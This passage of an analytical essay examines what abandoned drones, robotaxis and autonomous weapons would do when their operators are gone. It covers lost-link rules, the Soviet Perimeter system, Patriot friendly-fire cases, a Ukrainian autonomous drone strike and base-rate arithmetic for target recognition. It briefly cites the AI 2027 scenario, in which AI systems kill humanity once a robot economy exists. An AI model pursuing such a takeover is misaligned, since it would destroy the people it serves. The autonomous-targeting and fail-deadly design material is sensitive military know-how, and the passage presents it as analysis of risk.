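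*Robot Metabolism*, a 2025 paper by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University, reports experiments on robot repair and growth. The robots consist of short bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at the ends. The bars crawled together into flat shapes, and some of these folded up into three-dimensional robots. One robot, a tetrahedron, picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two thirds faster. The experiments show that machines can improve themselves with parts from their surroundings, but every bar came from the laboratory with its motors, battery and circuits already inside. The robots rearrange finished parts, as a patrol drone would if it could take a propeller from another, broken drone.

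Motors and chips are the hardest things to make. A machine shop without people could perhaps produce a crude motor from iron and copper, without rare-earth magnets, though it would weigh more for the same power. Making chips takes hundreds of steps, very pure chemicals and rooms almost free of dust, but chips have no moving parts and can work for decades. A fleet that could build everything except chips could move them from dead machines into new bodies, so it might last a long time without growing. A fleet of 10,000 that lost 10 per cent of its machines a month would have about 18 left after five years if it built no new bodies. If it replaced every body and recovered 95 per cent of the chips, it would have about 7,400.

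Writers on AI risk have recently asked whether advanced AI could close these gaps. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology, provided that AI had taken over all the thinking work and robots all the manual work. Their forecast is for a whole automated economy, with its own mines and chip plants, and people would first build much of it under AI direction. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has a similar order of events, and in its darker ending the AI systems kill humanity only after a robot economy is in place. Both works support the sceptics about a collapse today, because the machines would lose their human helpers before they could replace them. The sceptics' case is much weaker for a collapse that came after people had helped to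 build such an economy.

Running such an economy would also require software that can work for long periods and deal with its own mistakes. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Leading systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks, and a machine that repairs other machines would have to do both constantly.

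Later measurements are much higher. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and added that its current tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that. Some of the gap exists because METR's figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is a less demanding standard than "reliably". But the progress is large enough that the sceptical case should not rest on AI being unable to finish a day's work.

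The 16 hours measure how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model ran a machine unattended. The tasks are mostly software work on computers that people keep powered and cooled. Upkeep is also an endless series of tasks, and a system that succeeds half the time would get through ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. It can retry a failed program if it notices the failure, but it may not be able to retry a repair after drilling through the last spare battery.

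## What machines are built to do when nobody answers

Many machines would stop doing their jobs long before they became unable to run. Designers program in advance what a machine does when it loses contact with its operator. This lost-link behaviour takes six main forms: stopping, landing, returning to base, circling, self-destructing or carrying on.

Designers usually choose a rule for lost contact assuming that people will be back soon. A drone that circles gives its crew time to repair an antenna, and a car that stops needs somebody to restart it or tow it away. If nobody comes, the rule still affects where the machine ends up and how dangerous it is there.

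### Stopping in the road

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on many main roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends staff a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to make the traffic jams worse.

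By this account the link still worked, but there were too few people to answer. Even a small shortage of staff creates a growing queue. If cars send 30 requests a minute and staff can answer 25, then after ten minutes 50 cars are waiting and each new request takes two minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented, as Waymo has not published the real ones. A car that waits two minutes at a junction holds up everything behind it, including other taxis.

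In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes cars that appeared to stop in intersections and moving lanes, some blocking other robotaxis. Under the industry's standard for automated driving, the most capable cars should reach a safe condition without human help. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as safe. In his view, a car arguably belongs in a lower category if it simply pauses in a moving lane where a human driver would not.

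Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith also considered what would have happened if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication. The cars could then have received no help, which is much closer to the position of an abandoned fleet. If each car needed help at one junction in a hundred and waited for an answer that never came, about 37 per cent of the cars would still be moving after a hundred junctions and 5 per cent after three hundred. Most of the fleet would be at a standstill within a day or so, sooner if stalled cars blocked the others. The stalled cars would get in the way of people trying to leave the city.

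Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. All of this took staff and a working link. After a stop rule caused trouble, the company moved some way towards having its cars carry on. It has begun giving them more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

### Landing over a harbour

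An aircraft cannot pull over like a car. After the Sydney failure described below, the Australian academics Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts pointed out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that an aircraft without a pilot must find its own landing place, taking account of people, vehicles and buildings below. It must then get there, possibly with a fault or in bad weather. A simpler machine that cannot choose a landing place comes down wherever it is.

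On the evening of 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a display of about a thousand over Cockle Bay in Sydney. Most fell into the water, but six landed on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*). Nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency after take-off. It said some drones carried out "failsafe landing procedures in response to compromised positional accuracy" (LBC, 2026). This means those drones could no longer fix their positions accurately enough to fly in formation, so their software landed them.

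The drones still in the air depended on the pilots. According to the fuller version of the company's statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the pilots ordered the fleet to stop in mid-air, checked that it was stable and then sent the unaffected drones home. The radio-frequency explanation is still the company's own. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2026), classed the accident as involving a data link and expected to finish its report in the last quarter of the year.

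An earlier failure shows more clearly how a whole fleet behaves when contact breaks down. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* describes a display in Melbourne on 14 July 2023 that lost 427 of its 500 drones. The wind was more than twice as strong as the drones could handle, and the pilot did not know that the control computer displayed the wind speed. Drones drifted out of position and collided. The pilot ordered them to hold still, and soon afterwards the computer lost its connection to almost 400 of them within 20 seconds.

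At that moment the drones were following different rules. Many were hovering, as the pilot had ordered, some were trying to return, and others, mostly with autopilot faults, were landing where they were. Seven that were still connected were trying to continue the show. The ATSB concluded that the failsafe modes brought most of the fleet down into the water, where the drones could not float. Hovering would not have kept them in the air for long, since a full battery lasted about 26 minutes.

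Sending every drone home at once would probably have gone badly too. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another and relied on exact positions and timing to stay about 1.5 metres apart. The ATSB notes that a mass return was likely to cause many collisions, so pilots preferred to use the command for single drones or small groups. A broken antenna usually affects one machine, but the loss of a headquarters would trigger the same rule in every machine of an abandoned fleet at once, so a rule that engineers have tested on one drone may not work for five hundred.

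The Melbourne drones also had a mild self-destruct mechanism. If a drone crossed the edge of its permitted area and didn't come back, its motors shut off and it fell. This protects people outside the boundary, at some risk to anyone directly underneath. Falling wreckage from a large armed drone is more dangerous, and an enemy who could trigger the mechanism could destroy the whole fleet without firing. Self-destruct mechanisms can also fail, as they did on some of Japan's balloon bombs.

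### Military machines that lost contact

Military drones commonly return to base when they lose their control link. On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after take-off during a test in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal, the Navy had programmed it to return to base, but it flew northwest and entered restricted airspace around Washington. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says it was programmed to circle, which it also failed to do.

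It was about 40 miles from the capital, a Navy spokesman says in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. IEEE Spectrum, citing the *New York Times*, reports that operators needed about half an hour to regain control, and that the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it. The operators succeeded by switching to another ground control station, and they landed it safely. A Navy admiral blamed a "software logic flaw", according to The Register (2010). The flaw mattered because the software for lost links is supposed to work when nobody can correct it. Had there been no second station and no fighters, the helicopter would have gone on until something else stopped it. (The year before, the US Air Force had to bring down one of its own armed Reapers over Afghanistan.)

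Soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona lost contact with an Army Shadow reconnaissance drone on 31 January 2017. They searched for it and concluded that it had crashed and broken up nearby. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 600 miles away and missing a wing, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. Fortune (2017) gives the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles and notes that this one must have climbed above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges.

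CBS News also reports that a Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours, so it could have covered the distance at an average of about 70 miles an hour. The 77-mile figure probably describes its radio range, which is a poor guide to where a drone may come down once nobody is controlling it. In The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017), Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, contrasts the Shadow with a soldier who gets lost on an exercise at the fort, who would not keep walking until he reached Colorado.

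Several drones from the war in Ukraine have also strayed into other countries. In March 2022, a Soviet-built Tu-141, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone weighing several tonnes, crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Both Russia and Ukraine denied that it was theirs. In August 2025, a drone exploded in a field in southern Estonia. Estonian officials thought that it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for a target in Russia and that Russian interference with satellite navigation had pushed it off course.

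Neither case is clear evidence of what drones do when they lose contact with their operators, because long-range drones often fly a stored route without any contact. Both cases do show how easily a rule to return home could fail in a war. A drone that receives false satellite signals may miscalculate its position and then fly the wrong course home. Iran claimed to have captured an American stealth drone in 2011 by feeding it false signals, though nobody has confirmed this publicly.

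Stopping is usually safer at sea than in the air. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a US Navy test off California in August 2025 in which a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen unmanned boats adrift for almost an hour. Reuters relied on internal Navy documents and one unnamed person, and neither the Navy nor SpaceX responded. The account is believable, but it doesn't make clear whether the boats were deliberately programmed to stop or stopped because their software could do nothing else.

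A stopped boat can still block others. Reuters reported that in another Navy test a month earlier, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A software fault caused that accident, but boats could also collide after losing their link if some were programmed to stop and others to keep going.

### Why war favours carrying on

In peacetime, when a drone lands too readily, its operators lose a delivery or a light show. In a war, if an attacking drone lands or flies home whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop the attack with just a radio jammer, although the owners do recover a drone that flies home. An army that expects heavy jamming therefore has good reason to let its drones finish their attacks after losing contact.

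Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe one kind of "last mile" autonomy in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of AI. A person steers the drone for most of the journey, and software takes over if jamming cuts the connection. A Ukrainian company, TAF Drones, advertises a module that "enables precise targeting even if communication is lost". The software may have to work for only 30 seconds, the time a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes to cover its last 500 metres.

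Wood and colleagues call this use of autonomy a fail-safe because it protects the mission. Usually, though, a fail-safe weapon is one that becomes harmless when something goes wrong, and one that keeps attacking after it loses command is called fail-deadly. A government buying drones with a "fail-safe" could be getting either, so it should ask exactly what the drones do after they receive their last message.

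They expect the main problems with such systems to be reliability and targeting mistakes. Their example is a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software, according to its publicity, learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. This is a fair reason for doubt, although carefully chosen still pictures can be much more varied than ten hours of film.

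Last-mile autonomy poses a limited danger in an abandoned fleet, because the drone only finishes an attack that a person began, and nobody is left to launch another. The danger is much greater if the software is allowed to choose a new target after losing contact, or if the drone patrols and recharges by itself. Wood and colleagues expect designers to limit when autonomy takes over and to what extent. They leave open what an armed drone would do if it lost contact with the rest of its swarm, and name this as a likely core concern.

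Armed forces do not always choose machines that keep operating after losing contact. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the Navy accepts Starlink's weaknesses because of the benefits of a network available everywhere. A navy may find cheap boats that sometimes stop more useful than fully reliable but expensive ones.

### Perimeter

The best-known system built to act after its commanders were dead is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure that the country could still launch its nuclear missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership in Moscow. The Soviet Union tested it in 1984 and put it into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former insiders, especially the retired officer Valery Yarynich, and from two Americans who questioned them, the researcher Bruce Blair and the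 journalist David Hoffman.

According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on and gave permission in advance for a launch.
2. The system checked whether it still had contact with the leadership and the General Staff.
3. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shaking ground, light and radiation.
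4. If contact had gone and there had been explosions, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but that the leadership did not adopt it. Popular accounts still describe a computer that is always on watch and can start a nuclear war by itself. The rockets, the 1984 test and the system's general purpose are well established. The details of the sensors and the officers' instructions come from a few witnesses, and outsiders cannot check them. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. There is no good public evidence that Russia has since removed the officers.

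Contact can be lost for many reasons, so under Perimeter a lost connection alone was not enough to allow a launch. The sensors also had to detect signs of an attack, which made a false alarm much less likely. Yarynich argued that the system made war less likely, since leaders who trusted it could wait out an uncertain warning instead of launching at once. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter an American attack.

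Perimeter is a poor model for a fleet that goes on fighting for years. It would have acted once, and its rockets would have finished transmitting in less than an hour. It also left the last decision to living officers, who might have refused.

### Removing the limits on purpose

An army can also change its machines' rules shortly before it loses. Permitted areas, target lists and instructions to land after losing contact are mostly software, and whoever holds the signing key can replace them. Tamper protection doesn't prevent this, because the owner is authorized to make changes.

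There is no public record of an army doing this to a drone fleet, but defeated governments have ordered similar things. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left Kuwait in 1991. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations, but many officials and commanders, including his armaments minister, Albert Speer, avoided carrying it out. Hitler's order needed thousands of people to obey, while an update to a drone fleet might need only a handful, so refusal would be a much weaker safeguard.

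The update would still have to reach the machines while the links worked, and it would not reach drones that were switched off in a warehouse. It could not give the machines more fuel or missiles. A government would also have to accept the danger to its own people, who live closest to the drones. It seems more likely that a commander facing heavy jamming would switch the fleet from "land" to "continue" for sound military reasons and die before switching it back.

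### Orders written in advance

Britain has orders for a time when nobody can answer, though people rather than machines carry them out. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes written orders for machines, which Devitt calls advance control directives. She takes the idea from medicine, where since the 1970s patients have recorded which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would likewise record instructions in advance for an autonomous system that will be out of contact for a specified period. Devitt's less controversial examples include torpedoes sent to disable a ship and robots that search tunnels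 for trapped miners. She argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons ought to have such a directive, but she does not argue that these weapons are justified.

Most of the work would come before the directive was signed. The commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down events too fast for people to follow and speed up those too slow to hold anyone's attention, such as a long undersea patrol. The directive would then set out details such as the permitted missions, the expected terrain and weather, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which behaviour. During the mission, the machine would compare its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive, act within its limits and keep a record for the commander to read once contact resumed.

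Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model, citing a large body of evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover all the possibilities. War is at least as hard to predict. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that it cannot revise or depart from what its commander authorised. This reliability is an advantage on a mission of a few hours, but it becomes the main problem if the operators never come back, because the machine will keep following the directive long after the directive has stopped making sense.

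In a hospital, a relative or doctor can see that the patient's situation differs from the one the directive describes, and use judgment. An abandoned machine has nobody to do this, so the most it can do is check its directive against its sensors. That check can catch only changes that its designers expected and that a sensor can measure. The patrol drone on the river could find tents that its April map doesn't show and suspend its attacks there, but it would still mistake a harvester for a tank and could not tell that the war was over.

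The directive therefore needs to cover its own expiry. Devitt's definition includes a specified period, but her list of suggested contents has no separate entry for what the machine should do when that period ends. The army could require the patrol drone to receive a fresh directive through a cable at the pad each time it landed to recharge. Jamming would then not interrupt a flight under way, but if the barracks stopped issuing directives, the drone would be on the ground within four hours and would not take off again. The army might well refuse such a rule, since an enemy could clear the river of drones by bombing the barracks.

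## Whom abandoned weapons would harm, and why

An army that refuses such a rule may leave behind drones that can still attack after the army is gone. Whom they hit depends on how closely the people and objects around them match their stored target descriptions. The best-documented case of a drone that apparently selected its own target, with no link to its operators, comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine.

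### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in the city, 14 kilometres from the front line. The Insider reports that one failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. On 24 August, a *New York Times* investigation reported that software had picked the drone's final target.

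Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, says the evidence came from Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators. In the wreckage of Molniyas that had struck the city, they found video cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for an operator's signals. The software was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain pictures that the drones used for navigation and the code that listed what to attack. Officials showed the reporters two wrecked drones containing these minicomputers. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators also recovered modules from that attack.

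Investigators inferred that nobody was steering, since the drones had no antennas and none of the group was transmitting. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) concedes that a missing antenna would not settle the question, since an old-fashioned autopilot can fly to stored coordinates, but argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson board. Yet the same article describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, that used the board to match its camera's view with stored terrain, so navigation alone could explain why the board was there.

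The target list in the code is better evidence, but it doesn't show which of those targets, if any, the drone had recognised when it hit the wall. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says only that the software "most likely" chose the station's propane tanks. Findings from one Molniya also may not apply to another. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes one without an antenna that carried a different board, the FlyCore FC-202. All the investigators belonged to one side of the war, though Nvidia confirmed that the boards in the photographs were its own. The drone probably flew and aimed by itself, but its exact target is still a guess.

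Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Ukrainian quadcopters in autonomous mode had killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

The operators at Zaporizhzhia were alive, chose the petrol station and the hour, and later launched other attacks. But if they had all died just after the launch, the drones would still have killed the same three people. The case therefore shows that a drone already in the air can kill without a living operator. It is not evidence about machines that wait, recharge and search for weeks, because these drones were on a one-way flight that would have taken minutes.

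As far as anyone knows, the three people died because the software failed to steer round a building, not because it mistook them for a target. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them, but nobody would be doing that for an abandoned fleet.

### A target description that no longer fits

Recognition software can become less accurate when the world changes and nobody retrains it, a problem that Colijn and Podar (2025) call degradation in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Their examples include new army uniforms and changes in legal definitions. During a war, engineers can collect new pictures and send out an update, but after the operators are gone, the drone keeps using software trained on the old pictures.

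The patrol drone's description of a tank worked in April because nearly every tracked vehicle near the front was a tank. After a collapse, survivors might use tracked diggers to clear roads or an army's abandoned tracked carriers to haul food. Those vehicles would fit the same description, so the drone would target the people doing the most useful work.

A poor match between an object and what a weapon is programmed to target can also protect people. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones. They could work out what to cover from the pattern of earlier strikes and from the drones' code. Survivors without specialists to read the code would have to infer the targets from what got hit.

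### Friend-or-foe codes

A radar that checks whether an aircraft is friendly sends it a signal, and a transponder on board replies with a code. Armies change secret codes regularly so that a captured transponder soon becomes useless. An abandoned fleet would stop receiving new codes, and friendly aircraft using them would no longer send it a valid reply. If the fleet was designed to treat a missing reply as "unknown", little would change. If it was designed to count a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, its own side would begin to look hostile, much as it does to the faulty machine in "I Made You".

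A US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, killing both airmen aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, partly because of its flight path and partly because its transponder did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.

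The battery had a second way to identify friendly aircraft, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry believed that this might have made the codes harder to get, and that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to identify the jet as friendly. The link was poor for only a few days and the commanders were alive and at their posts, whereas a battery that had lost its headquarters altogether would have neither the codes nor the fuller picture.

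(The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it worked apart from other units. Soldiers still decided to fire, with about a minute to do it.)

US Central Command blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed seven other contributing factors. One was that programmers had based the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. Like the definition of murder in "Watchbird", the criteria were too broad from the start. Another factor was training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

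In April a Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, attributes the two shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures", so they don't show that automation alone was at fault. They are still evidence that a weapon can depend heavily on codes that somebody has to deliver.

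### Survivors who look like fighters

In pictures from a war, nearly everyone with a rifle is a soldier. After a collapse, civilians might carry rifles to hunt or guard a grain store, and wear army coats for warmth. Under the law of war, armed civilians are still civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, but detecting a gun on camera doesn't establish whether the person holding it is a civilian.

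A better camera would not solve this, because the drone would identify the rifle correctly but misinterpret what it meant about the person carrying it. There is no well-documented case of an autonomous weapon killing survivors for this reason, so the concern is based on how recognisers learn. They learn which features appeared together in their training pictures, and some of those features would no longer appear together after a collapse.

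A drone might kill a survivor wearing an enemy army coat but not one wearing a coat from its own army. Survivors who knew that the drones targeted people carrying rifles could leave theirs at home, but they would then be unarmed if they met bandits. Armed survivors may also be the people most willing to go out and disable the machines, so a fleet that targeted them would tend to kill those who could end the danger.

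### Surrender, ceasefire and medical work

Soldiers must not attack an enemy who surrenders, or medical staff who keep to their work. A person surrenders by giving a signal, such as waving white cloth or raising their hands, and somebody has to understand it. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloth at a small unarmed drone that was spotting targets for an American battleship. Their surrender worked because sailors were watching the drone's video.

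Programmers could train an armed drone to recognise raised hands, but they would also have to decide what it did next. It could only hold its fire, because it cannot take prisoners and guard them as a platoon does. If a rule protected people only while their hands were up, they would lose that protection when they lowered their hands to do everyday work such as digging potatoes.

A ceasefire is even harder for the fleet to recognize, because no sensor can detect it and the news would have to arrive as a valid message. Even people can reject such news. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he dismissed leaflets about the end of the Second World War as enemy tricks. He and his companions are thought to have killed about thirty islanders. He gave up when his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of duty.

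Relief work can look like military supply, since both involve convoys and people loading boxes into vehicles. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone with orders to track enemy movements that starts to follow aid convoys. People have made a similar mistake. In August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, wrongly concluded that it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers. A small computer with a few seconds to decide is unlikely to do better than trained staff who had eight hours. A painted red cross may not help, because it may not show up on a thermal camera.

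### Drift in position and time

A no-fire circle protects a hospital only if the drone can locate itself accurately. Suppose the circle on a patrol drone's map extends 500 metres around the hospital, but the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong by 700 metres. The drone will then place the hospital 200 metres outside the circle and could fire on it without breaking its rule.

Satellite positioning would become less accurate without ground crews. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures does not need it, but the pictures no longer match the ground after snow falls or buildings collapse. The Zaporizhzhia drones carried such pictures and one still flew into a building, though nobody has publicly established why.

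Clocks drift too. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours without a restart. Its software counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth cannot be stored exactly in binary, so a tiny error grew while the system stayed on. By then the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for a fast missile nearly 700 metres from its true position. The battery did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The army had warned crews that very long running times could cause trouble but had not said how long was too long. Corrected software arrived the next day.

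Restarting the system would have cleared the error. Designers assume that somebody will do such routine maintenance, and they rarely test a weapon for as long as an abandoned one might run. The drift made the weapon at Dhahran miss, and a similar error in a drone that attacks ground vehicles could move the explosion from the road to the house beside it.

### Machines that react to one another

In a third Patriot incident in 2003, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot, believing the battery was an enemy missile site, bombed a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Nobody was hurt.

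A person decided to bomb, but two abandoned fleets could get into the same kind of exchange without a human decision. If each fleet treats being tracked as an attack, a single mistake by one could start both firing. The fight might help survivors by using up ammunition, as long as it didn't happen over a town. A farmer who shot at a drone to drive it away could also provoke an attack.

Drones in a swarm can also share mistakes. Suppose each drone wrongly flags one civilian in a hundred, and the army requires two drones to agree before an attack. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same civilian only once in 10,000 times. But drones with the same software, looking at the same woman with a rake from nearly the same angle, will usually make the same mistake, so the second drone adds much less protection than the 1-in-10,000 figure suggests.

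### Base rates

A weapon whose recogniser still works as well as it did on delivery can go from hitting mostly fighters to hitting mostly civilians just because the mix of people around it has changed.

The Patriot figures show this effect. Over 30 days in 2003, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board puts this at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. By the board's account, Patriots fired at eleven targets, the nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the targets were friendly. The share was this high even though errors may have been rare. The board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and if the number was two million, the two shootdowns were one error per million observations.

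This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect could become after a collapse. Suppose a recogniser correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. Among F fighters and C civilians, the civilian share of those flagged is 0.01C ÷ (0.95F + 0.01C).

| Fighters | Civilians | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
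|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 10 | 9,990 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The top row might represent a battlefield that most civilians have left. The bottom row represents the same district after the fighters have gone home and the villagers have come back. If the river fleet fired its 24 missiles at people it had flagged, and each missile killed one of them at random, it would most likely kill no civilians in the first row and about 22 in the third.

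A better recogniser helps less than one might expect. With ten fighters among 10,000 people, a recogniser that wrongly flagged only one civilian in a thousand would still flag slightly more civilians than fighters. To bring the civilian share of those flagged back to 1 per cent, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 100,000. These figures assume that errors don't become more common, but armed survivors and outdated target descriptions would both increase them. If one civilian in five carried a rifle and the recogniser flagged them all, it would flag about 2,000 civilians.

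A person's risk over time also depends on whether the errors are random. If they were, someone who crossed the drone's path every day would have a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 100 days. If the errors depended on something lasting, such as a limp or a favourite coat, the same hundred people would be in danger every day and the others would be fairly safe. Real errors would probably be a mixture of the two.

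### Whether narrow target types would help

Armies can avoid much of this harm by building weapons that target objects instead of people, as most autonomous weapons other than mines already do. Farm machines don't emit military radar signals, and far fewer things look like a tank than like a soldier.

A simple calculation partly supports this reply. Suppose the district of 10,000 people has 200 large vehicles and no tanks, and the recogniser wrongly flags 1 per cent of whatever it examines. A drone that looks for tanks flags two vehicles, while one that looks for fighters flags a hundred people. All of these targets are mistakes, but the drone looking for tanks makes one-fiftieth as many.

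However, a weapon limited to a narrow type of target can still hit the wrong object. Both aircraft that the Patriots shot down had matched descriptions of missiles. The fighter pilot who bombed a Patriot radar hit the intended type of target, but the radar belonged to the pilot's own side. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the Patriot cases and three airliners that air defences shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Those three attacks killed 764 people, and in each a human crew decided to fire.

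A drone that attacks only one kind of target can still harm civilians if that target is civilian. Even one that recognises petrol pumps perfectly endangers whoever is filling a car. In Kharkiv, Russian forces hit 11 petrol stations in one week of spring 2026. The mayor, Ihor Terekhov, said they had used V2U drones programmed to attack petrol stations, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026). Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes aimed at petrol stations there in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people and injured 29, according to KQ2's *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (2026), a CNN report. The four probably include the three deaths of 6 July. People steered many of the drones that hit petrol stations elsewhere in Ukraine, and there is no public count of how many chose their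 own targets.

Software that recognizes only one class of object is also cheap to deploy. It can run on a consumer board that starts at $249, according to Hindustan Times, and Russia has put such boards in a drone it builds in large numbers. An army that limits itself to one type of target may therefore be able to afford a much larger fleet.

After a collapse, the danger from a narrow target list would depend on who still used the listed targets. A fleet that hunted working radars would soon find few, because radars need power and crews. A fleet that recognized tanks only when they were moving with hot engines would ignore the rusting ones. Targeting fuel pumps and propane tanks would be more dangerous, because people need them even in a war. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* describes a Swedish volunteer who plans to refuel as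 rarely as she can, and adds that Ukrainians have no such choice. Survivors would have even less choice, since the last fuel in the district might be in the fuel tanks that the drones were trained to find.

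## Whether anyone could switch them off

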